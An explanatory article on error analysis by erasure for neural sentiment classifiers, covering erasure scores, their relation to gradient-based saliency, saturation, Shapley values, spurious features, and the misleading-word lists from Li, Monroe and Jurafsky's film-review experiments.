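# Error analysis by erasure: finding what a neural classifier wrongly relies on

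## What it means to erase part of an input or a network

Error analysis by erasure is a way to find out why a neural network, a program that learns a task from examples, gets some answers wrong. An analyst removes part of what the network processes, such as one word of a sentence, then runs the unchanged network again and compares the results. If the network gives the correct answer a higher probability without that part, the part may have pushed it toward a wrong answer. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky proposed the method for networks that process language in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016).

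One example from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky is a line from a film review, "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The dataset labels it strongly positive, the highest of five ratings. When they deleted "bonehead", their best network gave that rating a higher probability than it did with the full line.

### From words to class probabilities

The network in this example is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. According to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the usual way to build one is to label a collection of texts by hand, then run a learning procedure that adjusts the classifier to reduce its error on those texts. The class that the dataset records as correct is called the gold label. The gold label for the "bonehead" line comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which labels 11,855 sentences and the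 phrases and words inside them.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky tested three related network designs on this collection. Li, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, an earlier paper with two of the same authors, set out the arithmetic behind all three:

1. The network replaces each word with a vector, a list of numbers (60 of them in that paper).
2. It takes the words in order. At each word it combines the word's vector with a running list of numbers carried over from the words before, by multiplying both by learned weights, adding the results and squeezing each sum into the range from −1 to 1. The entries in the running list are the hidden units.
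3. After the last word, the running list stands for the whole sentence. A function called softmax converts it into one probability per class, and the five probabilities add up to 1.

This plain version is a recurrent neural network, or RNN. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much old information the network keeps at each step and how much new information it adds. A bidirectional LSTM processes the sentence in both directions and joins the two results. It was the best of the three in the erasure paper, but it classified only 52.6 percent of sentences correctly.

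Error analysis means examining a model's mistakes to find their causes, usually in the hope of fixing the model. Jurafsky and Martin mention it as a source of ideas in older systems, where developers designed every feature by hand and could see which ones had gone wrong. Hidden units in a neural network don't have meanings assigned by a developer, and Li, Monroe and Jurafsky give this as their reason for wanting a new tool.

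To measure how wrong a network is on one sentence, they use log loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the gold label. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The erasure score is the relative change in this number, and for "bonehead" it was −0.82, so deleting the word cut the log loss by 82 percent. (The one-directional LSTM gave almost the same figure, −0.83.)

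We can't tell from the score whether the network misclassified the review. It may well have, since Li, Monroe and Jurafsky present the word as one that confuses the model, but they do not print the class it chose. An 82 percent cut would turn a mistake into a correct answer if it raised the gold label's probability from 0.10 to 0.66, but the same cut could also raise it from 0.60 to 0.91, in which case the network was already right before the word was erased.

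### Harm and benefit

An analyst can erase part of an input or a network by deleting an input word, setting one dimension of the word vectors to zero, or setting one hidden unit to zero while the network runs. The learned weights stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the missing part and from how the network responds to its absence.

A classifier from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook is small enough that we can work through erasure by hand. It is a logistic regression, which turns a single weighted sum into a probability (a neural network is roughly many of these stacked together). The classifier adds 2.5 for each word on a list of positive words, subtracts 5.0 for each word on a list of negative ones, subtracts 1.2 if the text contains "no", and includes a few other terms. The textbook's sample review criticizes a film for having "virtually no surprises" but recommends it.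 The review's sum is 0.833, which gives a 0.70 probability of "positive".

Deleting "great" from that review lowers the sum to about −1.67 and the probability of "positive" to 0.16. If the gold label is positive, this drop is a harm, and it marks something the classifier needs for its correct answer. Cancelling the "no" term instead raises the probability to 0.88, which is a benefit. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky interpret benefit as a sign of something that the model "inappropriately focuses its attention on", and this interpretation lets erasure be used for error analysis.

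The textbook example shows that this reading can be wrong. "No surprises" is a real complaint about the film, so a classifier should count it against a positive verdict. Removing the phrase makes the mixed review more positive and the correct answer easier to reach, even though the classifier was right to use it.

The harm done by an erasure shows what one particular trained network depends on, which may be quite different from what the task requires. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained networks on ready-made 50-dimensional word vectors, called GloVe, for eight word-level tasks such as tagging parts of speech. On almost all the tasks, erasing dimension 31 did far more damage than erasing any other. The values in that dimension tracked how common a word is. But tagging didn't require dimension 31. When they removed it along with dimension 26, which also tracked frequency, and trained new networks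 from scratch, tagging accuracy was 91.4 percent, against 91.2 percent before.

### Why not use gradients?

Gradient saliency, an earlier method, estimates which parts of an input matter with less computation than erasure. The gradient of a class score is a list of derivatives, one for each number in the input. Each derivative gives the rate at which the score would change if that number changed very slightly. Li, Chen and colleagues used the absolute value of each derivative as a measure of importance.

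They also reported a case where saliency misled them. Their plain RNN correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but the saliency scores were high only for "the plot is interesting" and close to zero for "I hate the movie". The network confidently classified the second clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have driven the classification of the full sentence despite its low saliency. Li, Chen and colleagues suggested that first derivatives are only a rough approximation and may not work well for highly non-linear networks.

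Li, Monroe and Jurafsky take up this complaint in the erasure paper, objecting that gradient saliency rests on the "overly strong assumption" that the class score is a linear combination of the input features. Scaling up the effect of a tiny change to a feature gives the effect of removing it in a linear model, but may not in a network with gates and squashing functions. Erasure avoids this extrapolation by removing the feature and recording what happens.

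Another difference matters for error analysis, though Li, Monroe and Jurafsky do not emphasize it. A saliency score without its sign does not show whether a word supports the correct answer or works against it. For example, "smartest" and "bonehead" could both have high saliency in the same review.

### "Attends to" means "relies on"

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky use the phrase "focuses its attention on" loosely. In their sense, a model that focuses its attention on "bonehead" relies on that word, meaning that its output would change if the word were absent. Attention is also the name of a specific mechanism in transformers, the network design behind current large language models. There, attention weights are non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the network uses them to take a weighted average of information from different words. The three networks in the sentiment experiment have no such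 weights.

Attention weights are a poor substitute for measuring importance by erasure. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, studied document classifiers whose last attention layer assigns weights to sentences. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest and ran the final layer again, then did the same for a randomly chosen sentence. Neither change altered the decision in 84 to 90 percent of test documents, depending on the dataset. They suggest this is partly because several sentences in a document can each be enough to classify it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often fail to correlate with gradient-based importance, and that very different weights can produce equivalent predictions.

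Large language models give further grounds for caution because they place heavy attention on the first token (roughly, the first word) of a text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this keeps information from different tokens from mixing too much. If so, a large weight can be useful for reasons that have little to do with the token's meaning. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised several small language models' attention weights on punctuation and words like "the" and "of" by 16 to 24 percent. Two of the models performed no differently. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they confirmed the increase only between tokens five positions apart but tested performance at distances of 40 to 90.

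### Spurious features and misread words

If erasing a word helps because the network was relying on it in a way that hurt its performance, the network could still have either of two quite different faults.

One is reliance on a spurious feature, in the everyday sense that *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives as "useful in the training data but unreliable in general". In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a simple classifier on film reviews and found that it counted "spielberg" as evidence of a good review and "seagal", after the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, as evidence of a bad one. It gave "seagal" more weight than "failure". To check whether a word is spurious, they look for nearly identical contexts with a different word in its place. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" has a close match in "it works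 under the direction of kevin", and both come from positive reviews, so the name was not what made the review positive. A classifier should ignore the name, because one that relies on it will tend to misclassify reviews of a bad Spielberg film.

"Bonehead", by contrast, is usually an insult, so a reader judging what a critic thought of a comedy has good reason to notice it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky put it among words whose context reverses their sentiment. Arguably the context here only cancels the insult, since "bonehead comedy" names a type of film and "smartest" supplies the praise. Either way, the network's mistake was in how it combined the word with its neighbours. Teaching it to ignore "bonehead" everywhere would correct its classification of this review but worsen its classification of others where the word is a complaint.

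Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a closely related distinction precise with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if some other fitting word replaced this one.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text that lacks it, and that has a different label, would produce the label in question.

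A director's name normally scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, while the word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Their example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Given that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", the sentence "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, but a reader couldn't tell without seeing the "not". Many other sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything. Both probabilities also depend on the sentence. "Titanic" is irrelevant in most reviews that mention it, but it matters in one that calls a film as good as *Titanic*.

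The terminology is not settled. Joshi and colleagues call both the director's name and "not" spurious, because neither is sufficient by itself. Gardner and colleagues, whose 2021 proposal *Informativeness and Invariance* discusses, count every simple correlation between a single input feature and a label as spurious, which would include "bonehead" and "wonderful" too. Error analysis needs a narrower sense, in which a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, because such features need a different repair from necessary ones. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a network's internal representation significantly hurt its performance.

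A suspicious correlation in the data does not prove that a network relies on it, either. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for word patterns that predict labels, then had a language model rewrite texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of a "contradiction" label by ten, but neither of the two networks they tested relied on it. They ran the same test on 13 strongly predictive patterns of wording in two film-review datasets, and the network's probabilities moved by less than 0.01 on average. They had expected this, since the task measures sentiment and sentiment words therefore correlate with the label. The film-review result comes from one network and one training run. Rewriting also tests something different from erasure. A rewrite that removes "bonehead"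 has to keep what the word contributed to the meaning, while deletion removes that too, so a word can have a large erasure score even if rewriting the text without it barely changes the network's probabilities.

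## How the erasure score is calculated and how it relates to gradients

Let S be a network's log loss on the full input and S′ its log loss after an erasure. The erasure score is

score = S′/S − 1

For "bonehead" the score was −0.82, so S′ was 0.18 times S. Because log loss is a logarithm, multiplying it by a number raises the gold label's probability to that power. Erasure therefore changes a gold probability of P to P^(1 + score), so we can work out what a published score would mean for any starting probability.

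### The sign of the printed equation

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky print a formula with the opposite sign to the score above. Their Equation 1 defines importance as the average over examples of (S − S′)/S, or 1 − S′/S, where S is minus the logarithm of the gold label's probability. Under this formula "bonehead" would score +0.82, but their table gives −0.82, and they explain in the caption that a negative value means the model predicts better without the word. They also call S the log-likelihood, which normally means the logarithm without the minus sign. Defining S that way wouldn't change the sign of the score, because dividing by S cancels the minus sign.

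The largest reported scores confirm that the error is in the printed formula, not the tables. The bidirectional LSTM has a score of 104 for "masterpiece", but (S − S′)/S can never exceed 1 because S′ can't be negative. The scores must have been calculated as (S′ − S)/S. Anyone who uses the printed formula and takes the lowest values to find words that mislead the network would instead get the words it most needs.

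*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a survey of 26 methods that work by removing features, uses the sign that the tables require. To explain a model's loss, it defines the value of a set of features as minus the loss with those features present. A feature's importance is the value of the full set minus the value without that feature, which is S′ − S.

### Why −0.90 and +104 are hard to compare

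The lowest score that Li, Monroe and Jurafsky list for their best network is −0.90. If the gold label has a probability of 0.01 before that erasure, S is 4.61, S′ is a tenth of that, and the probability rises to about 0.63. For a score of +104, if the gold label starts at a probability of 0.99, S is 0.010, S′ is 105 times as large, and the probability falls to about 0.35.

In terms of probability, these two erasures do about equally large amounts of good and harm. Their scores look nothing alike:

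| Measure | Gold probability 0.01 → 0.63 | Gold probability 0.99 → 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure score, S′/S − 1 | −0.90 | +104 |
| Change in log loss, S′ − S | −4.14 | +1.05 |
| Change in probability | +0.62 | −0.64 |

The score cannot go below −1, because log loss cannot be negative and an erasure can at most remove all of it. The score has no upper limit, because S gets close to zero when the network is very confident in the correct label, and S′ can grow without bound.

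This lopsidedness distorts averages. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky rank each word by its average score over all the test sentences that contain it. One sentence with a score of +104 outweighs 115 sentences with a score of −0.90, so a word could mislead the network in almost every sentence where it appears and still have a positive average.

It also complicates comparisons between networks. "Masterpiece" scores 104 in the bidirectional LSTM, 32 in the one-directional LSTM and 3.3 in the plain RNN. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky see a similar pattern across other sentiment words and suggest that gates make LSTMs better at focusing on them. They may be right, but differences in confidence alone could produce part of the gap, and the published scores can't distinguish the two explanations. If erasing a word lowers the network's probability to 0.35, the word scores 104 if the probability started at 0.99 but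 only 3.7 if it started at 0.80.

Negative scores cause a bigger problem for error analysis. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 also scores −0.90, although the network was already right. Sorting by score therefore mixes bad mistakes with correct answers that became slightly more confident. The plain difference S′ − S is −4.14 for the rise from 0.01 and −0.09 for the rise from 0.90, so it better suits an analyst looking for mistakes. The examples below use this difference unless they mention the score.

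### Gradient times input as an estimate of erasure

Gradients and erasure are more closely related than the dispute between them suggests. Take any output f of a network and treat it as a function of one number x that the network processes. Erasing x means moving it to zero, so the output moves from f(x) to f(0). If g is the slope of f at x, and h is the rate at which that slope is changing, the Taylor expansion (a standard way to predict a function's value at one point from its behaviour at another) is

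f(0) = f(x) − g·x + ½h·x² − …

Dropping everything after the second term and rearranging leaves

f(x) − f(0) ≈ g·x

The left side is the number's true effect on the output, as erasure measures it. The right side is gradient times input. A word is a vector of numbers, so its estimate is the sum of these products over the vector's entries. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) also describes gradient times input as a first-order approximation of the change in the output when an input is set to zero. In a linear model the dropped terms are all zero, so the estimate is exact.

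Li, Chen and colleagues begin with the same expansion, approximating the class score as a weighted sum of the entries in the word vectors, with the derivatives as weights. Their saliency score is the absolute value of each weight, so it leaves out both the weight's sign and the value of the input.

Suppose a class score is 3a − b, with a = 0.1 and b = 2. The saliency of a is 3 and the saliency of b is 1, so a looks more important. But erasing a lowers the score by only 0.3, while erasing b raises it by 2. Saliency ranks the two inputs in the wrong order and doesn't show that b was working against the class. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about squared gradients. The lowest-ranked inputs tend to be unimportant words, when an analyst would hope to find words that contradict the class.

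Keeping the sign fixes this and also lets us use gradients for error analysis. Let f be the log loss of the gold label. If g·x is positive for a word, erasing that word should lower the loss, to first order, so the word may have misled the network. Dividing −g·x by S gives a first-order estimate of the erasure score.

*Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014) starts from a Taylor expansion and multiplies the gradient of a loss by each word's vector. It takes the absolute value of the result and calculates the loss for a pseudo-label made from the network's own prediction instead of the gold label, so it can't show which words push the network away from the gold label. Keeping the sign and using the gold label would have produced a gradient version of the 2016 erasure method.

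Gradient times input estimates the effect of setting a word's vector to zero, which differs from deleting the word because deletion also moves every later word up one place. Arras and colleagues removed words from film reviews both ways and got similar results, so the difference may not matter much for sentiment.

### Saturation and the choice of output

The approximation can fail because of the terms it drops. For example, a classifier with a single input x might give the wrong class a probability of sigmoid(5x), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the wrong class has a probability of 0.99995. Setting x to zero lowers this to 0.50, so x is responsible for almost the whole mistake.

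The sigmoid is nearly flat ("saturated") at that point, with a slope of 0.00023. Gradient times input is therefore about 0.00045, while the true effect is 0.50. An analyst who relied on the gradient of the probability would conclude that x hardly mattered.

The result is completely different if the output is the gold label's log loss, which in this classifier is ln(1 + e^5x). For large x that function is almost a straight line with a slope of 5. Here is the same input under three choices of output:

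| Output | Gradient times input | True effect of x |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.00045 | 0.50 |
| Number inside the sigmoid, 5x | 10 | 10 |
| Log loss of the gold label | 10.0 | 9.3 |

Each row uses the same network, input and method. Differentiating the probability gives an estimate that is too small by a factor of about 1,100, while differentiating the log loss gives one that is 7 percent too large. So a finding that "gradients miss this feature" is incomplete without specifying which output was differentiated. Li, Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about which output they use, since they define saliency with the class score but describe their plots as derivatives of the loss.

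The number inside the sigmoid gives an exact result here because this classifier has only two classes and one linear step. With five classes, each class has its own raw score before the softmax. Erasing a word could raise the gold label's raw score and still lower its probability, if the other classes' scores rise by more. For this reason, Arras and colleagues found differences in raw score less informative than differences in probability.

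Log loss also has a weakness, which is that its gradient nearly vanishes when the classifier is confidently right. This happens in the same classifier when x = −2. Erasing x would raise the log loss by 0.69, but gradient times input predicts a rise of only 0.00045. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports the same problem in tracing a language model's outputs back to its training documents. The gradient of log loss vanishes for a target that the model predicts with confidence, even if that target expresses the fact of interest. The problem does less harm in error analysis, because the gradient of the gold label's loss is strong when the network is confidently wrong and weak when it is confidently right and there is no error to explain.

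Choosing a better output doesn't help if the flat region is inside the network. Suppose the classifier first computes tanh(5x), which lies between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by 10 before the sigmoid. At x = 2, the log loss and the true effect of erasure are almost the same as before, 10.0 and 9.3, but gradient times input for the log loss drops to 0.0000008. Recurrent networks apply a squashing function at every word, so saturation inside the network could explain why saliency was low for "I hate the movie" in the plain RNN that Li, Chen and colleagues examined, though they didn't test this.

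One way to avoid this problem is to use differences instead of gradients. DeepLIFT, the method in *Not Just a Black Box*, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network, which works even where the gradient is zero. A later paper on the method, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), leaves open how to apply it to recurrent networks and how to choose a good reference.

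Another option is to keep more terms of the Taylor expansion. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second-order terms for language models, along with two other signals, on the grounds that first-order methods can underestimate an input's influence or miss it entirely. In the sigmoid example, the second-order term alone would raise the estimated effect on the wrong-class probability only from 0.00045 to 0.0027, while the true effect is 0.50. The term adds little deep in the flat region, where the slope is close to zero and hardly changes, and is more useful near the bend.

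How much this matters depends on how often real networks operate in such regions. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports that, in a small language model solving school maths problems, the first-order estimate for scaling down one token's internal state was typically within about 10 percent of the measured effect. This is fairly reassuring, but the check covered only eight solutions, and an estimate that is typically accurate can still be far off in saturated cases.

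### Gold label or predicted class

Each of these calculations needs a target class, the class whose probability, score or loss the analyst tracks. The erasure score uses the gold label. Many explanation methods instead use the class the network predicted, so they also work on unlabeled examples.

On correctly classified inputs the two are the same. On a mistake with two classes they are mirror images, since whatever lowers the probability of the wrong class must raise that of the right one. With five classes they can come apart. Suppose a network gives a very positive review the following probabilities before and after an erasure:

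| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive (gold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| One word erased | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Removing this word lowers the probability of the predicted class, "negative", by 0.40, so the word looks decisive when that class is the target. Its score is exactly zero when the target is the gold label. The word caused this particular error, but without it the classifier still makes a milder error.

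Arras and colleagues used both the true class and the predicted class as targets. They used the true class to test whether a method finds words that matter, because their network classified only 46.3 percent of full sentences correctly on the five-class task. To understand why the network classified a single sentence as it did, they recommend the predicted class. For example, the network misclassified "it never fails to engage us". An explanation for the predicted class showed that the network had not taken "never" into account, though it handled the word properly in the shorter "never engages us". Arras and colleagues suspect that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed the effect of "never".

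The best evidence of what misled a network is probably a word whose erasure both lowers the predicted class's score and raises the gold label's score. The gold label is needed because only a comparison with the correct answer can show that an erasure helped.

### Redundant cues

Erasing one part at a time, which many papers call leave-one-out, can miss the influence of parts that duplicate each other's effect, and no choice of output fully fixes this. Suppose a review contains two misleading words, and either is enough to lower the gold label's probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Erasing one word changes nothing because the other is still there, so each scores zero. Erasing both cuts the log loss from 2.30 to 0.11, a score of −0.95.

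Log loss does reveal a milder version of this. Suppose two words each add 10 to the number inside the sigmoid, for a total of 20. Erasing one still leaves the wrong class with a probability of 0.99995, but the log loss falls from 20 to 10, so the score is −0.50. The blind spot is complete only when the second cue adds nothing to the network's output once the first is present.

Real cues often fall between these cases. *TempShap* (2026) reports a synthetic forecasting test in which two features are equally noisy copies of the signal that drives the answer. Leave-one-out credited the pair with about half of their combined value. The credit stayed above zero, presumably because two noisy copies are better than one. Covert and colleagues warn that correlated features can receive scores near zero even if they are important together.

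Li, Monroe and Jurafsky found something similar in word vectors. After they removed the dominant dimension 31 and retrained, dimension 26 became dominant. Unlike erasure, retraining changes the weights, but the result shows how a part can have a modest score even if it would take over another part's role when that part is missing.

The erasure paper also describes a method that can catch redundant words, although its stated purpose is to handle phrases and longer passages. The method searches for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the network's decision. Trying every set is impossible for long texts, so Li, Monroe and Jurafsky used reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose which words to remove. The reward is 1 divided by the number of words removed if the decision changes, and zero otherwise. An extra penalty discourages removing words scattered through the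 text.

They ran this search on hotel reviews with ratings from 1 to 5. Any change in the predicted rating earned the reward, so a misclassified review could move from one wrong rating to another. Their bidirectional LSTM predicted the correct rating for only 30 to 51 percent of reviews, depending on the aspect of the hotel being rated. Rewarding only changes to the correct rating would turn the search into a form of error analysis.

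### Averages that hide a shortcut

Averaging over examples can also hide the cases where a feature misleads the network, even if every individual score is perfect. Suppose a network relies on a shortcut that works for 90 examples out of 100. Erasing it raises the log loss by 0.5 on each of those 90 and lowers it by 2.0 on each of the other 10. The average change is (90 × 0.5 − 10 × 2.0)/100 = +0.25, an increase in loss, so the shortcut looks like a useful feature.

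The shortcut is, in a sense, useful on these data. The average erasure score would turn negative only if the shortcut failed on more than 20 of the 100 examples, which could easily happen on texts from another source. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky define the average for a vector dimension over training examples, where a shortcut is most likely to work, so their plots of dimensions are poorly suited to finding shortcuts. Their list of misleading words avoids this problem because each entry is one word in one sentence.

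Dividing by S makes the masking worse, because the network tends to be confident on examples where the shortcut works, which makes S small and the positive scores very large. A better summary would keep the misclassified examples separate, or report both the average and how often erasure helps. Neither summary is conclusive by itself, since erasing almost anything will improve a few predictions by accident.

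### Shapley values

The best-known alternative to leave-one-out is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. All parts start out missing and are added back one at a time. A part's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that part is added, averaged over all possible orders. If the output is the gold label's log loss, a positive value means that the part tends to make the prediction worse.

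The Shapley value splits the increase in loss equally between the two misleading words above. Whichever word is added first raises the loss by 2.20 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1.10. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) gives the same example with two identical models instead of two words. The pair is worth 1, and so is either model alone, so each receives a Shapley value of ½ even though removing just one would change nothing.

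A Shapley value averages a word's effect over every order in which the words can be added, and leave-one-out measures only the effect when the word is added last. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) splits each image into 196 patches, so the effect of removing one patch from the full image gets only 1/196 of the weight in that patch's Shapley value. The rest of the weight goes to the effects of removing the patch from images that already lack other patches.

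Shapley values and leave-one-out scores measure different things, so the Shapley value isn't simply the more accurate of the two. *MinShap* (2026) points out that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it is redundant once the others are present. For the two misleading words, Shapley values correctly show that both contribute to the error, and leave-one-out scores correctly show that deleting either one alone won't fix it. Shapley values are therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate, and leave-one-out scores for predicting the result of a single edit.

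### What each method costs

Erasure needs one run of the network for each erased part, plus one for the full input. Gradient times input needs one forward and one backward pass, which together produce the derivatives for every word. Arras and colleagues point out that the difference in computation is larger than it first appears in a recurrent network, because each run must go through the whole text. A hotel review of 120 words takes about 14,400 steps by erasure (120 runs of 120 steps) and about 240 by gradients.

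The number of runs hardly matters for a single sentence, and the runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. Erasing words also works when the analyst can't access the model's weights, because it requires only the outputs. The number of runs grows quickly when the analyst erases combinations of parts, and testing every pair of words in a 120-word review takes 7,140 runs. Exact Shapley values require every subset, as Covert and colleagues note, which means about a million runs for a 20-word sentence, so in practice people estimate them from a sample of subsets.

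For long prompts, even erasing one part at a time takes a lot of computation. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, combine erasure with gradients. They give each part of a prompt a variable that runs from fully present to fully removed, and expand the model's output as a Taylor series in those variables. Backpropagation, the usual algorithm for computing gradients, gives the first-order terms exactly. They estimate the higher-order terms by changing all the variables at once in random directions, and they run exact erasures for the few parts where the estimate is likely to be poor. For a given accuracy, the number of model runs doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

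The guarantee holds only if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, which they would not for a function as sharply saturated as sigmoid(5x) at x = 2. Liaw and colleagues checked the first four orders on a small language model, using a prompt of 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. They found that the terms shrank once they set the answer passage aside and measured its effect exactly. They call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that with only 12 passages, running all 12 erasures may be faster.

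## Lists of words whose removal improves the prediction

The main evidence for erasure as a method of error analysis is three lists of words, one for each network in the sentiment experiment. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky deleted words from film-review sentences one at a time and scored each deletion against the gold label. For each network, they listed the 50 or so words with the most negative scores, each with its source sentence.

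The gold labels behind these lists come from *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). Socher, Perelygin and colleagues had three people rate every sentence and phrase on a 25-position slider, then merged the positions into five classes from very negative to very positive. The raters saw the texts in random order and out of context, so a label reflects how a sentence strikes a reader, which may differ from the critic's opinion of the film.

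The bidirectional LSTM chose the gold label for 52.6 percent of whole sentences, the one-directional LSTM for 50.1 percent and the plain RNN for 45.3 percent. Many of the errors were probably in how positive or negative a sentence was, rather than in which of the two it was. The best network that Socher and colleagues built got 45.7 percent of sentences right with five classes, but 85.4 percent when it only had to tell positive sentences from negative ones.

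### Four patterns of failure

These are the ten most negative scores for the bidirectional LSTM:

| Erased word | Score | Gold label | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| revelatory | −0.90 | Negative | "flat, but with a revelatory performance" |
| lacks | −0.88 | Positive | "what it lacks in originality it makes up for in intelligence" |
| shame | −0.84 | Positive | "evokes shame among all who are party to it" |
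| skip | −0.83 | Positive | "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" |
| lackadaisical | −0.82 | Positive | "a loose, lackadaisical charm" |
| by-the-books | −0.82 | Positive | "a fairly by-the-books blend of action and romance" |
| misses | −0.82 | Very positive | "an audience that misses the summer blockbusters" |
| bonehead | −0.82 | Very positive | "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" |
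| dingy | −0.81 | Positive | "wagers in dingy backrooms or pristine forests" |
| enjoying | −0.81 | Negative | "i should be enjoying this" |

In all ten, the erased word usually has the opposite sentiment to the gold label. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky find four patterns in the full list:

1. A sentiment word describes the film's story or subject. "Shame" is what the film evokes, not a complaint about it. Another example is "happy" in "happy ending".
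2. The context reverses a word's usual sentiment, as with "bonehead".
3. The word describes something unreal, or the sentence is ironic. A critic who writes "i should be enjoying this" is not enjoying it. Another critic recommends low expectations as "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film", and there "best" scored −0.80.
4. The word belongs to a concession. "Revelatory" praises one performance in a film that the critic calls flat. "Pleasing" scored −0.72 in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort".

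The paper doesn't report how many entries fit each pattern. By a rough count, 30 of the 48 entries for the bidirectional LSTM erase a word whose usual sentiment is the opposite of the gold label.

### Misread words and spurious ones

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky interpret these as words that the network wrongly focused on, but some of them, like "bonehead", are useful evidence in other sentences. "Misses" is also among the 60 words whose erasure hurts the bidirectional LSTM most, with an average score of 4.1 over all the test sentences that contain it. "Best" averages 4.9. "Misses" is a bad sign in general, but here the network failed to account for the fact that the audience was longing for blockbusters. In most of the listed cases, the network similarly combined a relevant word badly with its neighbours.

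Combining words of opposite sentiment is difficult for other systems too. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities*, studied phrases that contain at least one positive and one negative word, such as "smartest bonehead". For most of these phrases, the words' sentiments and parts of speech did not reliably predict the phrase's sentiment. A system that also used the words themselves and their vectors got just over 80 percent right. Dankers and Lucas (2023), in *Non-Compositionality in Sentiment*, later collected ratings of how non-compositional the sentiment of 259 phrases is and used them to evaluate sentiment models.

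Concessions are even harder to classify. Socher and colleagues tested networks on 131 sentences of the form "X but Y" in which the two halves differ in sentiment. They counted a sentence as correct only if the network correctly classified both halves and the part of the sentence that joins them. Their best network got 41 percent of the sentences right.

Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, reached similar conclusions without erasing anything. They trained four kinds of classifier, including a bidirectional LSTM and the transformer BERT, on six sentiment datasets, then read the test sentences that all four got wrong and tagged the likely difficulties. They tagged 185 sentences as mixed in sentiment (nearly a third of these had a "but" clause), 58 as ironic and 38 as containing modal statements such as "it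 could have been more". One of their examples of irony, "If Melville is creatively a great whale, this film is canned tuna", is also on the erasure list for the plain RNN, where "great" scored −0.69. They also found 132 sentences with idioms, which single-word erasure is poorly suited to finding because the error doesn't come from any one word.

Only a few entries look like spurious features. The clearest is "dahmer", in a very positive sentence about an actor's performance as the serial killer. It scored −0.72 in the bidirectional LSTM and −0.70 in the one-directional LSTM. The plain RNN's list includes an actor's surname, "newton", at −0.71. These names resemble the "seagal" that Wang and Culotta found, but we would need a check like theirs, with a different name in nearly the same context, to know whether the networks had learned to associate these names with negative sentiment.

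A spurious feature that usually helps the classifier predict correctly would appear among the words whose erasure makes the prediction worse. That list includes "screenwriters" for the one-directional LSTM, with an average score of 2.9, and "pet" for the bidirectional LSTM, with 4.1. Neither word obviously expresses an opinion. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky don't comment on these words or print the sentences containing them, so they could be shortcuts or just parts of meaningful phrases.

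### Erasures that change the correct label

The erasure score uses the same gold label for a sentence before and after a word is deleted, but three people chose that label for the full sentence. Deleting a word can make the label wrong.

Negation is the clearest example. Five of the 48 entries for the bidirectional LSTM erase "n't", "not" or "none". One very positive review calls its subject "a good film – not a classic, but odd, entertaining and authentic". Erasing "not" makes the review call the film a classic, so the network's greater confidence in "very positive" (a score of −0.74) is reasonable for the new sentence and doesn't show an error on the original. In the plain RNN's list, deleting "n't" from "is n't it great ?" turns a compliment into a real question.

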